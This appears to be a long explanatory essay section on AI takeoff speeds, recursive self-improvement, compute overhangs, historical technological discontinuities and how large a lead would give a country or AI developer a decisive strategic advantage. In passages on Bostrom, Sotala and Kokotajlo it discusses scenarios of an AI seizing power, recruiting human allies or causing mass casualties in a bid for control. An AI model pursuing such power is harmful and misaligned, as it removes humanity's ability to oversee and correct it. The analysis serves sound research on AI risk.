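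A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that secrets will be much easier to keep once AI systems do the research, because no human employees would know anything worth leaking and no human spy could join the team. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the world if it were years, or perhaps only months, ahead in AI and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The rest of the world would therefore have a great deal of power over the outcome, because a small country that still needs imports is easy to blockade.

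Secrecy would also do little about machines that are already abroad. The essay points out that American AI systems would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American AI might direct a German factory that builds robots, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales, and Chinese companies might make those sales instead. In the interview with MacAskill, Davidson considers whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the race to build industry with it.

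The essay concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. According to the essay, an alliance led by the United States is the most likely to try, aiming to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending its existing limits on chip exports. A small group that seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government might also try. An appendix argues that a single company outgrowing the world is less likely, but still "strikingly plausible".

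Members of such an alliance would have their own reason to hesitate. If 51 of 100 equally wealthy people can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. According to the essay, though, a shared ideology might hold an alliance together, and a single country's government could stop any part of the country from breaking away.

Space might offer another way to get ahead, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. According to the essay, taking resources in space would mostly let an already dominant country stay dominant, unless a modest lead were enough to claim nearly all of them.

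Even an attempt at peaceful growth may therefore create conflict. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to guard its research, forbid exports and cut trade with countries that had done it no harm. Hanson had warned against this behaviour. Other governments would notice it while they still held a large share of the world's industry, and some of them would have nuclear weapons.

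## Whether AI progress comes in jumps

A self-copying factory's growth changes abruptly once it can make all its own parts. One AI developer could get far ahead of the rest of the world within days only if AI has a similar threshold, beyond which extra ability makes a much bigger difference. Writers on AI have suggested two ways this could happen. AI might be able to improve itself substantially only above some level of ability, or the computing power for very capable AI might already exist when somebody finds the method that uses it.

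### Two possible thresholds

The first threshold could work through Yudkowsky's *k*, the average number of further improvements that each improvement directly leads to. An AI that programs badly contributes nothing to its own design, but *k* rises as it gets better. When *k* is 0.9, each improvement eventually produces a total of ten, counting itself. At 0.99 the total is a hundred, and at 1 it has no limit. A smooth rise in ability can therefore have abrupt consequences. There would be some warning, since progress would already be unusually fast at 0.9, but it would be short if *k* were rising quickly.

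People usually cite human evolution as evidence for such a threshold. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar structure, yet only humans have science and industry. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that an AI well above the level of John von Neumann would almost certainly be able to reach superintelligence. He thought the threshold might even be below human level, but he was less confident the lower the level.

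The second possibility is an *overhang*, meaning computing power that already exists when the missing method arrives. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. At that rate, if researchers found a method three years after the world had enough hardware for it, there would be about 35 times as much computing power as the method needed.

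Training creates a second kind of overhang, because it takes far more computing power than running one copy of the finished model. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it learns from, while running it takes two for each token it generates. Suppose a data centre trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. The same machines could then generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or 500 billion a day. That is enough to run about 580,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. The true number would be lower, because hardware runs less efficiently when it generates text, but whoever trained the first AI able to replace a human researcher could still run a very large number of copies immediately.

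Overhang is close to design-ahead in reverse, since the machines are already running in data centres and the design is missing. Either can produce a sudden result after years of quiet accumulation, and rivals can accumulate the same things. But an overhang needs no foresight, because companies buy chips for work they already have. It also avoids the main weakness of design-ahead, because the chips are already known to work.

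An overhang builds up only while hardware grows faster than people can use it. AI companies now use new chips as soon as they get them, and they constantly improve their methods. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two thirds each year. Companies therefore get most of the benefit of more hardware as it arrives. A large overhang would still exist if some undiscovered method were far better than the present ones, but nobody can measure that in advance.

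Some people have cited overhang as a reason to hurry. If hardware is scarce when very capable AI first appears, its developers will have less of it to use for expansion. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, made this argument in 2023, and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to make the strongest general case for an early, gradual arrival. The argument is weaker coming from a company that is also buying as many chips as it can, because those purchases add to the hardware available later.

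### Jumps in the history of technology

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, noted other reasons to expect a jump. Grace (2015) wrote that software seems open to groundbreaking insights, and that people can use a new algorithm without building a factory. She and her colleagues asked the public to suggest past technologies that had made sudden leaps, and offered to pay for good examples.

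*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports results for 37 technological trends, although Grace counts 38 in the summary. For each data point in a trend, the researchers extended the earlier progress as a straight line or an exponential curve, and counted how many years ahead of that forecast the point was. They called a lead of ten years or more a discontinuity, and a lead of more than a hundred years a large discontinuity. Grace then judged which discontinuities were "robust", or clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend.

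Ten events passed both tests:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- the first nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor that works at much higher temperatures than earlier ones

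Another five events put progress between ten and a hundred years ahead of the earlier trend. A further 48 put it at least ten years ahead, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse for those jumps to mean much.

Nuclear weapons are the most relevant case for a decisive lead. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That was about eleven doublings at once, or some 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate of two doublings in a thousand years. Grace's 2015 figure was about 6,000 years, and AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* gives about 7,000. Yet Grace found no clear jump in destruction per dollar, which helps to explain why the American monopoly was less decisive than the weapons' power might suggest.

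She connected the size of the leap with four circumstances. Fission was a newly discovered source of energy. By the time physicists realised that a bomb was possible, building one was already worth a huge effort. The American government spent about $23 billion on it in 2018 dollars. And a chain reaction needs a critical mass, so a bomb with slightly too little uranium won't work. AI also has huge spending and might have a similar threshold, but people have been expecting it for decades.

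Several of the other jumps came from steady progress that became visible only when it crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved for years before they could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. When two pilots crossed it in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the fastest liner. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Somebody who followed the range and speed of aeroplanes, rather than only crossing times, could have seen the jump coming. The same could be true of self-improving AI if its ability rises steadily towards a level at which it suddenly becomes useful for research.

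About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress measured. But the researchers mainly studied technologies that people suspected had jumped, so Grace treated the one-third figure as an upper limit for technology in general. Two of the trends were about AI, and neither jumped much. Chess programs improved so evenly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that drew many researchers to neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered a short period.

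Whether something counts as a jump also depends on what people expected. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential continuation of earlier ship sizes, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the continually accelerating curve that British warship sizes had been following. Grace also noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those at least one such change came with a discontinuity. If AI progress did jump, it might well be faster afterwards.

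### Christiano's case for a weaker version first

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known argument against a sudden takeoff in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He argued that a somewhat worse version of something valuable usually becomes possible a little earlier, and that somebody will have built it if it is useful. An AI that is excellent at improving AI should therefore follow one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre one would have sped up research, so the excellent one would arrive in a world that was already changing fast.

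Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that British economic output looks like a smooth exponential curve even across the industrial revolution. Progress isn't always smooth, since a nuclear bomb explodes only if it reaches a critical mass. The expectation of smooth progress is most reliable when many competitors have spent years trying to profit from each small advance, which describes AI companies in 2026 better than nuclear physicists in 1939.

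Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for anything like science, so their lack of science shows little about what a mind slightly simpler than ours could do if somebody designed it to do science. AI companies design for usefulness, so he argued that they should find the intermediate steps that evolution had no reason to take.

Christiano also proposed a test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows 2.8 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take annual growth of 19 percent, and doubling in one would take 100 percent. The word "slow" is misleading, since even the four-year doubling would be the fastest growth in history. AI Impacts compares the test with Bostrom's categories, in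 which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano called slow would count as moderate for Bostrom.

Yudkowsky thought economic output was the wrong thing to watch. In 2021 he wrote that he expected growth to stay near 5 percent until an AI killed everyone within seconds, so there would never be a year of explosive growth to measure. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that people may lose control of events before growth looks unusual. In an example from the discussion of that essay, output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven. An observer would feel sure that something new had begun only at the end of those seven years.

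Neither kind of doubling has happened, so Christiano's test has no result yet. His argument also implies that weak self-improvement should be visible before strong self-improvement, and researchers can look for the weak form without waiting for economic output to double.

### How Drexler and Yudkowsky revised their accounts

Drexler thought AI progress would be gradual. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, he argued that people had been wrong to imagine advanced AI as a single mind that improves itself. Developers build AI systems to perform tasks, which he called services, such as translating a text or designing a chip.

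AI research also consists of tasks, such as writing code, choosing training data and checking results. As AI services take over more of these tasks, research speeds up and produces better methods, which improve the services. This loop runs through many separate systems and the people who direct them, so no system has to rewrite itself or have aims of its own. Eventually the services together could do almost any task, including developing new services, without there having been a first superintelligent machine.

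He had changed his ideas about assemblers in a similar way, replacing the free-moving replicator with machines fixed to a factory floor. Here he replaced the self-improving agent with a collection of services. Both changes remove the part that might get out of control, but neither rules out fast growth. In the 2019 report he estimated that a machine performing about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second could exceed the basic functional capacity of a human brain. Such machines were already on sale, so he was in effect accepting that an overhang existed.

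Drexler's picture depends on developers continuing to build separate services. Customers may prefer one system that carries out a whole project, and companies now sell AI agents that work alone for hours. Such an agent might still call on many specialised services, so the difference is partly one of degree.

Yudkowsky also changed part of his account. In 2008 he had expected the decisive progress to come from a program that understood and rewrote its own design. Deep learning, in which people train large neural networks on large amounts of data, came first. In 2017 he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the game of Go entirely by playing itself. It took three days to overtake the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky thought the result showed that events were even further from Hanson's expectations than he himself had predicted.

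In 2021 he wrote that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had defended against Hanson. He still thought it very likely that a sufficiently capable AI could climb to superintelligence. He now distinguished this from the claim that, before AI reached that threshold, its ability might rise quickly for a long time just because people added computing power and training time. If that rise carried an AI past the threshold, the climb to superintelligence would follow closely.

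Yudkowsky took the error as a sign that reality could be more extreme than his arguments required. But it also supports Christiano, because systems that cannot redesign themselves have become useful, profitable and well known, as he would expect to happen before any system could redesign itself.

### How a steady index and a leaping benchmark can both be true

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many AI benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. To give a sense of the scale, Cunningham and colleagues note that the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The best score has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, and faster than it did before.

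Scores on individual benchmarks can jump. A well-known case is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find fairly easy. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved about 5 percent of them. That December, an early version of its o3 model solved about 76 percent.

An S-shaped curve can connect the two. Epoch AI builds its index on the assumption that a model does badly on a test much too hard for it and almost perfectly on one much too easy, with a steep climb between. Take an invented benchmark on which a model with index *C* scores

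score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.4(C − 165)</sup>)

and let the index rise by a constant 15 points a year.

| Months elapsed | Index | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 157.5 | 5% |
| 12 | 165 | 50% |
| 18 | 172.5 | 95% |
| 24 | 180 | 99.8% |

Nothing sudden happens to the model, yet its score goes from 5 to 95 percent in a year.

Steady improvement in an AI's accuracy can produce a jump in its ability to complete long tasks, because one mistake can ruin them. An AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a hundred-step task in 0.6 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Improvements in accuracy therefore have little practical value until the AI can reliably finish the whole task.

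A steady index should therefore reassure a rival only to a limited extent. If the ability that mattered were breaking into another country's computers, an AI could go from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding within a year while the index stayed on its usual trend. The ability that matters most for a takeoff is AI research.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more evidence than any other company. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes the model as far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. It adds that, by Anthropic's own measurements, AI has not yet brought about a lasting doubling of the speed at which the company makes progress.

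METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) six weeks later. Anthropic let it examine private data and interview employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

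The two findings are compatible. If AI accounts for just over half of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.45 times its earlier level, well short of doubling it. METR also had newer data, including scores for unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Zvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains why outsiders had seen less. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one step up, at the Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. That is much harder to argue once the internal models are included.

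METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended prospectus quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. It based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

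Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster. That motive is reasonable, but the public is left with one group's judgement about one company over about a year.

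If the figure is right, progress has sped up but has not yet jumped. A year at 1.9 times the old rate leaves Anthropic about eleven months ahead of the old trend, while AI Impacts counted an advance as a discontinuity only if it was at least ten years ahead. The work also resembles Drexler's account more than Yudkowsky's, since human researchers remain in charge and use AI mainly as an assistant. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

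Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. People tend to overestimate such gains. Even if these reports are accurate, the overall pace of research has so far less than doubled, presumably because research also has to wait for experiments and computing time.

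Adoption has moved more abruptly than results. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of the daily spending on AI by the company's median researcher. Spending rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 by June, held steady into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last rise came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows how quickly a company can start using a better model, but researchers can spend more on AI without discovering more.

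### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition, for which they use the Epoch index, multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of better algorithms > 1

They take the return to research as about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort spent improving it have both roughly tripled each year. For the last quantity they use 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The loop then sustains itself if the middle quantity is at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one point better makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

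To estimate the actual value, the paper compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, a figure the paper considers very likely too high. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 percent per point, compounded.

These numbers give an estimate of something very like Yudkowsky's *k*. One extra point on the index leads to 9 percent more research effort, which eventually leads to better algorithms worth about 0.56 of another point. That in turn leads to about 0.31 of a point, and so on, for a total of

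1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 points

On this estimate, feedback more than doubles the effect of outside improvements but cannot keep progress accelerating without them.

The average may hide a recent rise, which is likely according to the paper. Under its formula, a true doubling of research productivity would meet the condition if it came from a model improvement of less than about 4.5 points. Anthropic's staff reported a doubling within a few months, but that was in productivity at their own tasks, and total research effort also depends on computing power. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

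The paper also explains how progress could jump and then stall. Suppose a system's computation is split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total computation from 100 units to 55, so the whole system becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a thousand times more efficient would leave the system just under twice as efficient as it was originally. The early gains would look like a takeoff, but progress would then nearly stop until AI learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and expect it to happen where results take little effort to check.

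For the same reason, AI could improve quickly at narrow tasks, such as optimising code, but slowly at work that is harder to judge. A developer might then have extraordinary programs for AI research without a comparable advantage in running factories or armies. The paper allows that a narrow system might discover methods that make it broadly capable, so a jump in one ability could spread to others.

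Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include the wider economy in their model, so that higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, AI automates all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. That is very fast by historical standards, but long enough for rivals to notice, copy and respond.

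A much faster rise would have to come mainly from better algorithms, because chips and data centres take time to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements in algorithms paid off only at large scale. In an extreme version of this, ability equals

C = min(A, T) × T

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until more computing power arrives. An automated laboratory in that position might make a century's worth of discoveries in a month and then have to wait for hardware to use them. That would be the opposite of an overhang and much closer to design-ahead, with a stock of finished designs and no machine yet able to run them.

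## How long a lead an AI developer would need

An AI developer that wants to dominate its rivals needs a lead long enough for its systems to become far stronger before anyone else makes the same advances. A lead of a few weeks may be enough if those advances take days, but even five years may be too short if they take decades.

### Bostrom's definition and his three speeds

The best-known version of this comparison is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to achieve complete world domination, whether or not the project that has it chooses to use it.

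Such an advantage requires a single holder. Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for a reading group on the book, that the copies of one AI might together do more valuable work than all of humanity without giving anyone such an advantage. That would happen if many customers each controlled some of the copies, as is usual when companies sell software.

Bostrom defined a takeoff as the time an AI takes to go from roughly matching one ordinary adult to far exceeding the combined abilities of humanity. In a fast takeoff, lasting days at most, people could do little except carry out plans they had already made. In a moderate one, lasting months or years, governments could use existing institutions but would not have time to build new ones. A slow one, lasting decades or more, would leave time to try different policies, train experts and negotiate treaties.

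He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, although he admitted that such a change had no precedent "outside myth and religion". His reasoning starts from a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. One was that an AI that had just learned to read as well as a ten-year-old might absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. Developers have already used up much of that opportunity, because today's language models learn from enormous amounts of text before they can do anything useful.

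He also expected the effort to grow, because the AI would supply more and more of it. He called the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does the *crossover*. In his example, outside effort alone doubles the AI's capability every 18 months. After the crossover the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and growing a thousandfold takes just under 18 months. If capability at the crossover is 1 and *t* is the number of months since then, his equation has the solution

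capability = 1 / (2<sup>1 − t/18</sup> − 1)

The table adds a rival that follows the same curve six months later.

| Months since the leader's crossover | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 8 to 1 |
| Just under 18 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 260 to 1 |

The rival stays six months behind throughout, but that gap gives the leader a far larger advantage at the end than at the beginning. By contrast, if replicators copy themselves at a fixed rate, the ratio between the two sides stays the same until one of them runs short of power or material.

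Bostrom meant the example only as an illustration. It assumes that the AI gets easier to improve as it gets better, the opposite of what Hanson expected, and it gives infinite capability after 18 months. Deciding when to start counting the months is also hard, because AI systems in 2026 do some tasks better than most people and fail at others that most people find easy. Bostrom allowed in a note that a system might cross one of his baselines gradually.

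### Past races compared with the length of a takeoff

To estimate how far ahead a leading project might be, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union had competed. He called his estimates of the gaps between the two countries very approximate.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
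| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

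The length of a lead depends on what counts as the same technology, as the fusion bomb shows. Bostrom's table gives 1953 for the Soviet Union, when it tested a bomb that included some fusion reactions. But his figure of 36 months fits the 1955 test, which he describes in a note as the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb. If the 1953 test counts, the gap was less than a year.

A one-week takeoff would be shorter than every gap in the table. The first project would finish before the second had begun, so its superintelligent system would have no competitor. A one-year takeoff would be shorter than three of the gaps and longer than the other three, so the first project might or might not finish before the second began. A ten-year takeoff would be longer than all of the gaps, so several projects would be improving at the same time, each able to watch the others and copy what worked.

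Six races between the same two superpowers are a small sample, and all six required rockets or bombs. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions, which need no new factories, might be a better comparison for AI. He also noted that technology spreads much faster now than it did when China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years. With more competitors, the gap between the first two is likely to be smaller, though he expected only a handful of projects to have the resources to matter.

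Drexler wrote in 1986 that a lag as short as a single day could be fatal. Bostrom asked how long leads usually are, but both compared the lead with the time that rapid growth takes. A one-day lead is enough only if the important growth happens within hours. A lead of several months, which Bostrom considered more typical, could be enough even if the growth took weeks.

Bostrom's comparison of takeoff lengths with past races seems to be his own. He knew Drexler's earlier argument, since he had cited *Engines of Creation* on a decisive lead in his 2005 paper on the singleton, but he does not cite Drexler for this comparison. In the notes to his chapters on takeoff speed and decisive advantage, he mentions Drexler only once, when he compares how researchers react to public fear of their work with the history of nanotechnology. He also thanks Drexler in the book's acknowledgements for discussions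 and for advice or research help.

### How a slower takeoff could still produce one winner

Two projects can be in the middle of a takeoff at the same time and still end up far apart. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three to reach superintelligence. If one project starts six months before the next, it reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom compared them to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap widens once the one in front reaches the top and starts down the other side.

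Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, questioned whether an AI would need a decisive advantage to do terrible harm. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) proposed the term *major strategic advantage* for a level of advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". An AI that killed hundreds of millions of people in a failed attempt at power would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one. An AI with a major advantage might not aim to rule, or it might act early because a more powerful AI could otherwise take over first.

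Causing a catastrophe could therefore require a much shorter lead than domination would, or no lead at all. A laboratory months behind the best one could still build a system able to cause a disaster. This matters for safety, but it does not make a single winner more likely. If many groups can do catastrophic damage to one another, the result may look more like Gubrud's dangerous stand-off than Drexler's leading force.

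Sotala also described a route to a decisive advantage that needs no sudden jump. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he imagined AI systems making up a growing part of the economy. As they become more useful, people have more reason to build them and let them make decisions, until the systems together hold most of the real power. No developer needs a lead for this to happen. But the systems would have a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense only if they acted together, and competing companies would have given them different goals.

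Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one group could win even if many groups shared in the growth. He was answering people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution. They thought trade and stolen technology would keep competitors close together, and that weaker powers would form coalitions against anyone who got ahead.

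He answered that when progress is faster, a lead of the same length puts a developer further ahead. Suppose a country with technology thirty years ahead of everyone else's could conquer the world. If AI made progress ten times as fast, a three-year lead would be enough, and if it made progress a hundred times as fast, less than four months would be. Bostrom's table shows that leads of that length are common.

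This works only if the leader can keep its advances secret for as long as before. If secrets still take three years to reach rivals, a leader whose research runs ten times as fast will be thirty years ahead, measured at the old pace of research. If they now take only three or four months, its lead will be about three years, as it was before. Spies and copyists would have the same AI tools to help them, so there is little reason to expect research to speed up without leaks speeding up too.

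Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage) that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed". He advised against including the essay in an annual collection and offered an improved version.

The lead a developer needs also depends on whether it alone gets the faster research. Suppose a rival is six months behind and AI speeds up research tenfold. If the rival must develop that AI itself, it stays six months behind, but those six months now amount to five years of progress at the old rate. If it can rent the same AI from the leader or from somebody else, it can do six months of its old work in about 18 days, so a leader that sells access to its best research system also gives up its lead.

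### Copying, theft and government control

Paul Christiano replied to Bostrom in Grace's reading group. He observed that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the technology makes up for the group's small size. Such a group usually earns more by selling the technology than by keeping it to itself. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

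Even a thousandfold gain would not give the team most of the world economy. Its output would be equivalent to about $10 trillion a year, or roughly an eighth of world output at the time. A reader objected that a group could dominate the world without outproducing it, because being able to defeat the main armies would be enough. Christiano answered that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. A company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same $10 trillion.

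He made an exception for a sudden change in what is valuable. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent if AI research suddenly became worth more than everything else. He thought this unlikely, especially if people saw it coming and the price of such companies rose in advance.

Rivals can also hire a leader's staff. Bostrom expected this to matter less once AI systems did the work, because a system has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe. For now, people run the laboratories, and each one who leaves takes some knowledge of which methods work.

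Theft could be faster. Bostrom acknowledged that an early self-improving AI might be especially easy to steal, since a thief could carry it on a portable drive. A reader in Grace's group asked why a government that had obtained the leader's code could not run it as soon as the leader did. Another replied that the code might be written for different computers, and that the thief might take a while to accept that its own approach was worse. If the thief needs two months to get a stolen system working, a six-month lead shrinks to about two months. Even then, a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies.

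A rival that falls too far behind may find copying harder. In Bostrom's cycling analogy, a rider who drops too far behind the leader is no longer sheltered from the wind. Similarly, a laboratory may be unable to use a discovery that depends on chips, data or methods it does not have.

Governments could take the lead away from whichever company had it. Bostrom expected a state to nationalise any project on its territory that seemed close to a takeoff, provided that officials noticed in time, which they might not. Leo Szilard had to persuade Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt before the American government looked into an atomic bomb. A moderate takeoff would give officials months to act, but a fast one would give them almost no time, so they would have to intervene before it began.

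If governments took over their leading AI companies, the gap between countries would matter more than the gap between companies. A government that merged several laboratories could pool their secrets and use all their chips on the best method. The merged project might be further ahead of foreign rivals than any one of the companies had been.

Readers of Bostrom have also cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better weapons defeated states with millions of people. Others in Grace's group replied that disease killed huge numbers of the defenders and that many local people joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies too. That is reasonable, but Spain's technological lead was much larger than any one AI developer has had over another.

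### What today's gaps would be worth

Epoch AI found that the lead on its Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed in front for about seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models.

The formula for the assembler race, force ratio = 2<sup>L/T</sup>, gives a rough idea of how much advantage such leads could give. *L* is the lead and *T* is the time the useful stock of machines takes to double. The table assumes that both sides start with the same amount of machinery and grow at the same rate.

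| Doubling time | What doubles | Seven-week lead | Four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Robot production at the present trend | 1.03 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 year | Fully automated industry with present technology | 1.1 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 7 months | The world's AI computing capacity | 1.2 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 month | An assumed rate | 3 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 1 week | Industry on the fastest estimates | 128 to 1 | About 170,000 to 1 |

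At the rates in the first three rows, neither lead is close to decisive. A seven-week lead would give a 10-to-1 advantage only if the stock doubled about every 15 days, and a four-month lead only if it doubled about every 37 days. Nothing in the AI industry now grows that fast, except perhaps the number of copies of a new model in the first days after training, when its owner starts running it on chips it already has.

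The formula also assumes that the same side stays ahead. The leader in AI changed seventeen times in 28 months, which suggests that a short lead has not helped its holder build a longer one. This could change if AI systems begin to do most of the research, since a better model would then directly speed up work on the next one.

An index of test scores is a poor measure of power. It measures how well a model answers questions and completes tasks, but a country's strength also depends on how many copies it can run and what equipment those copies control. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most work, the amount of AI a country can run will largely determine its economic power, much as its labour does today. A country with a slightly older model than its rival's but twice as many chips could get more work done.

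Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a seven-week lead in methods is equivalent to having about 16 percent more computing power, and a four-month lead to having about 44 percent more. A rival that could afford the extra chips would cancel the lead.

But models that are close on the index can differ greatly in a particular ability. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, a seven-week lead is worth about two points and a four-month lead about five. On the invented benchmark used earlier, if the leading model solves 50 percent of the tasks, a model two points behind it on the index solves 31 percent, and a model five points behind solves 12 percent. If the tasks were attacks on a rival's computers, that difference could matter a great deal.

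It also matters which country the companies are in. When one American company overtakes another on the index, the United States is no further ahead of China than before. In a war, the important gap would be between the best models each government could use, including unannounced ones.

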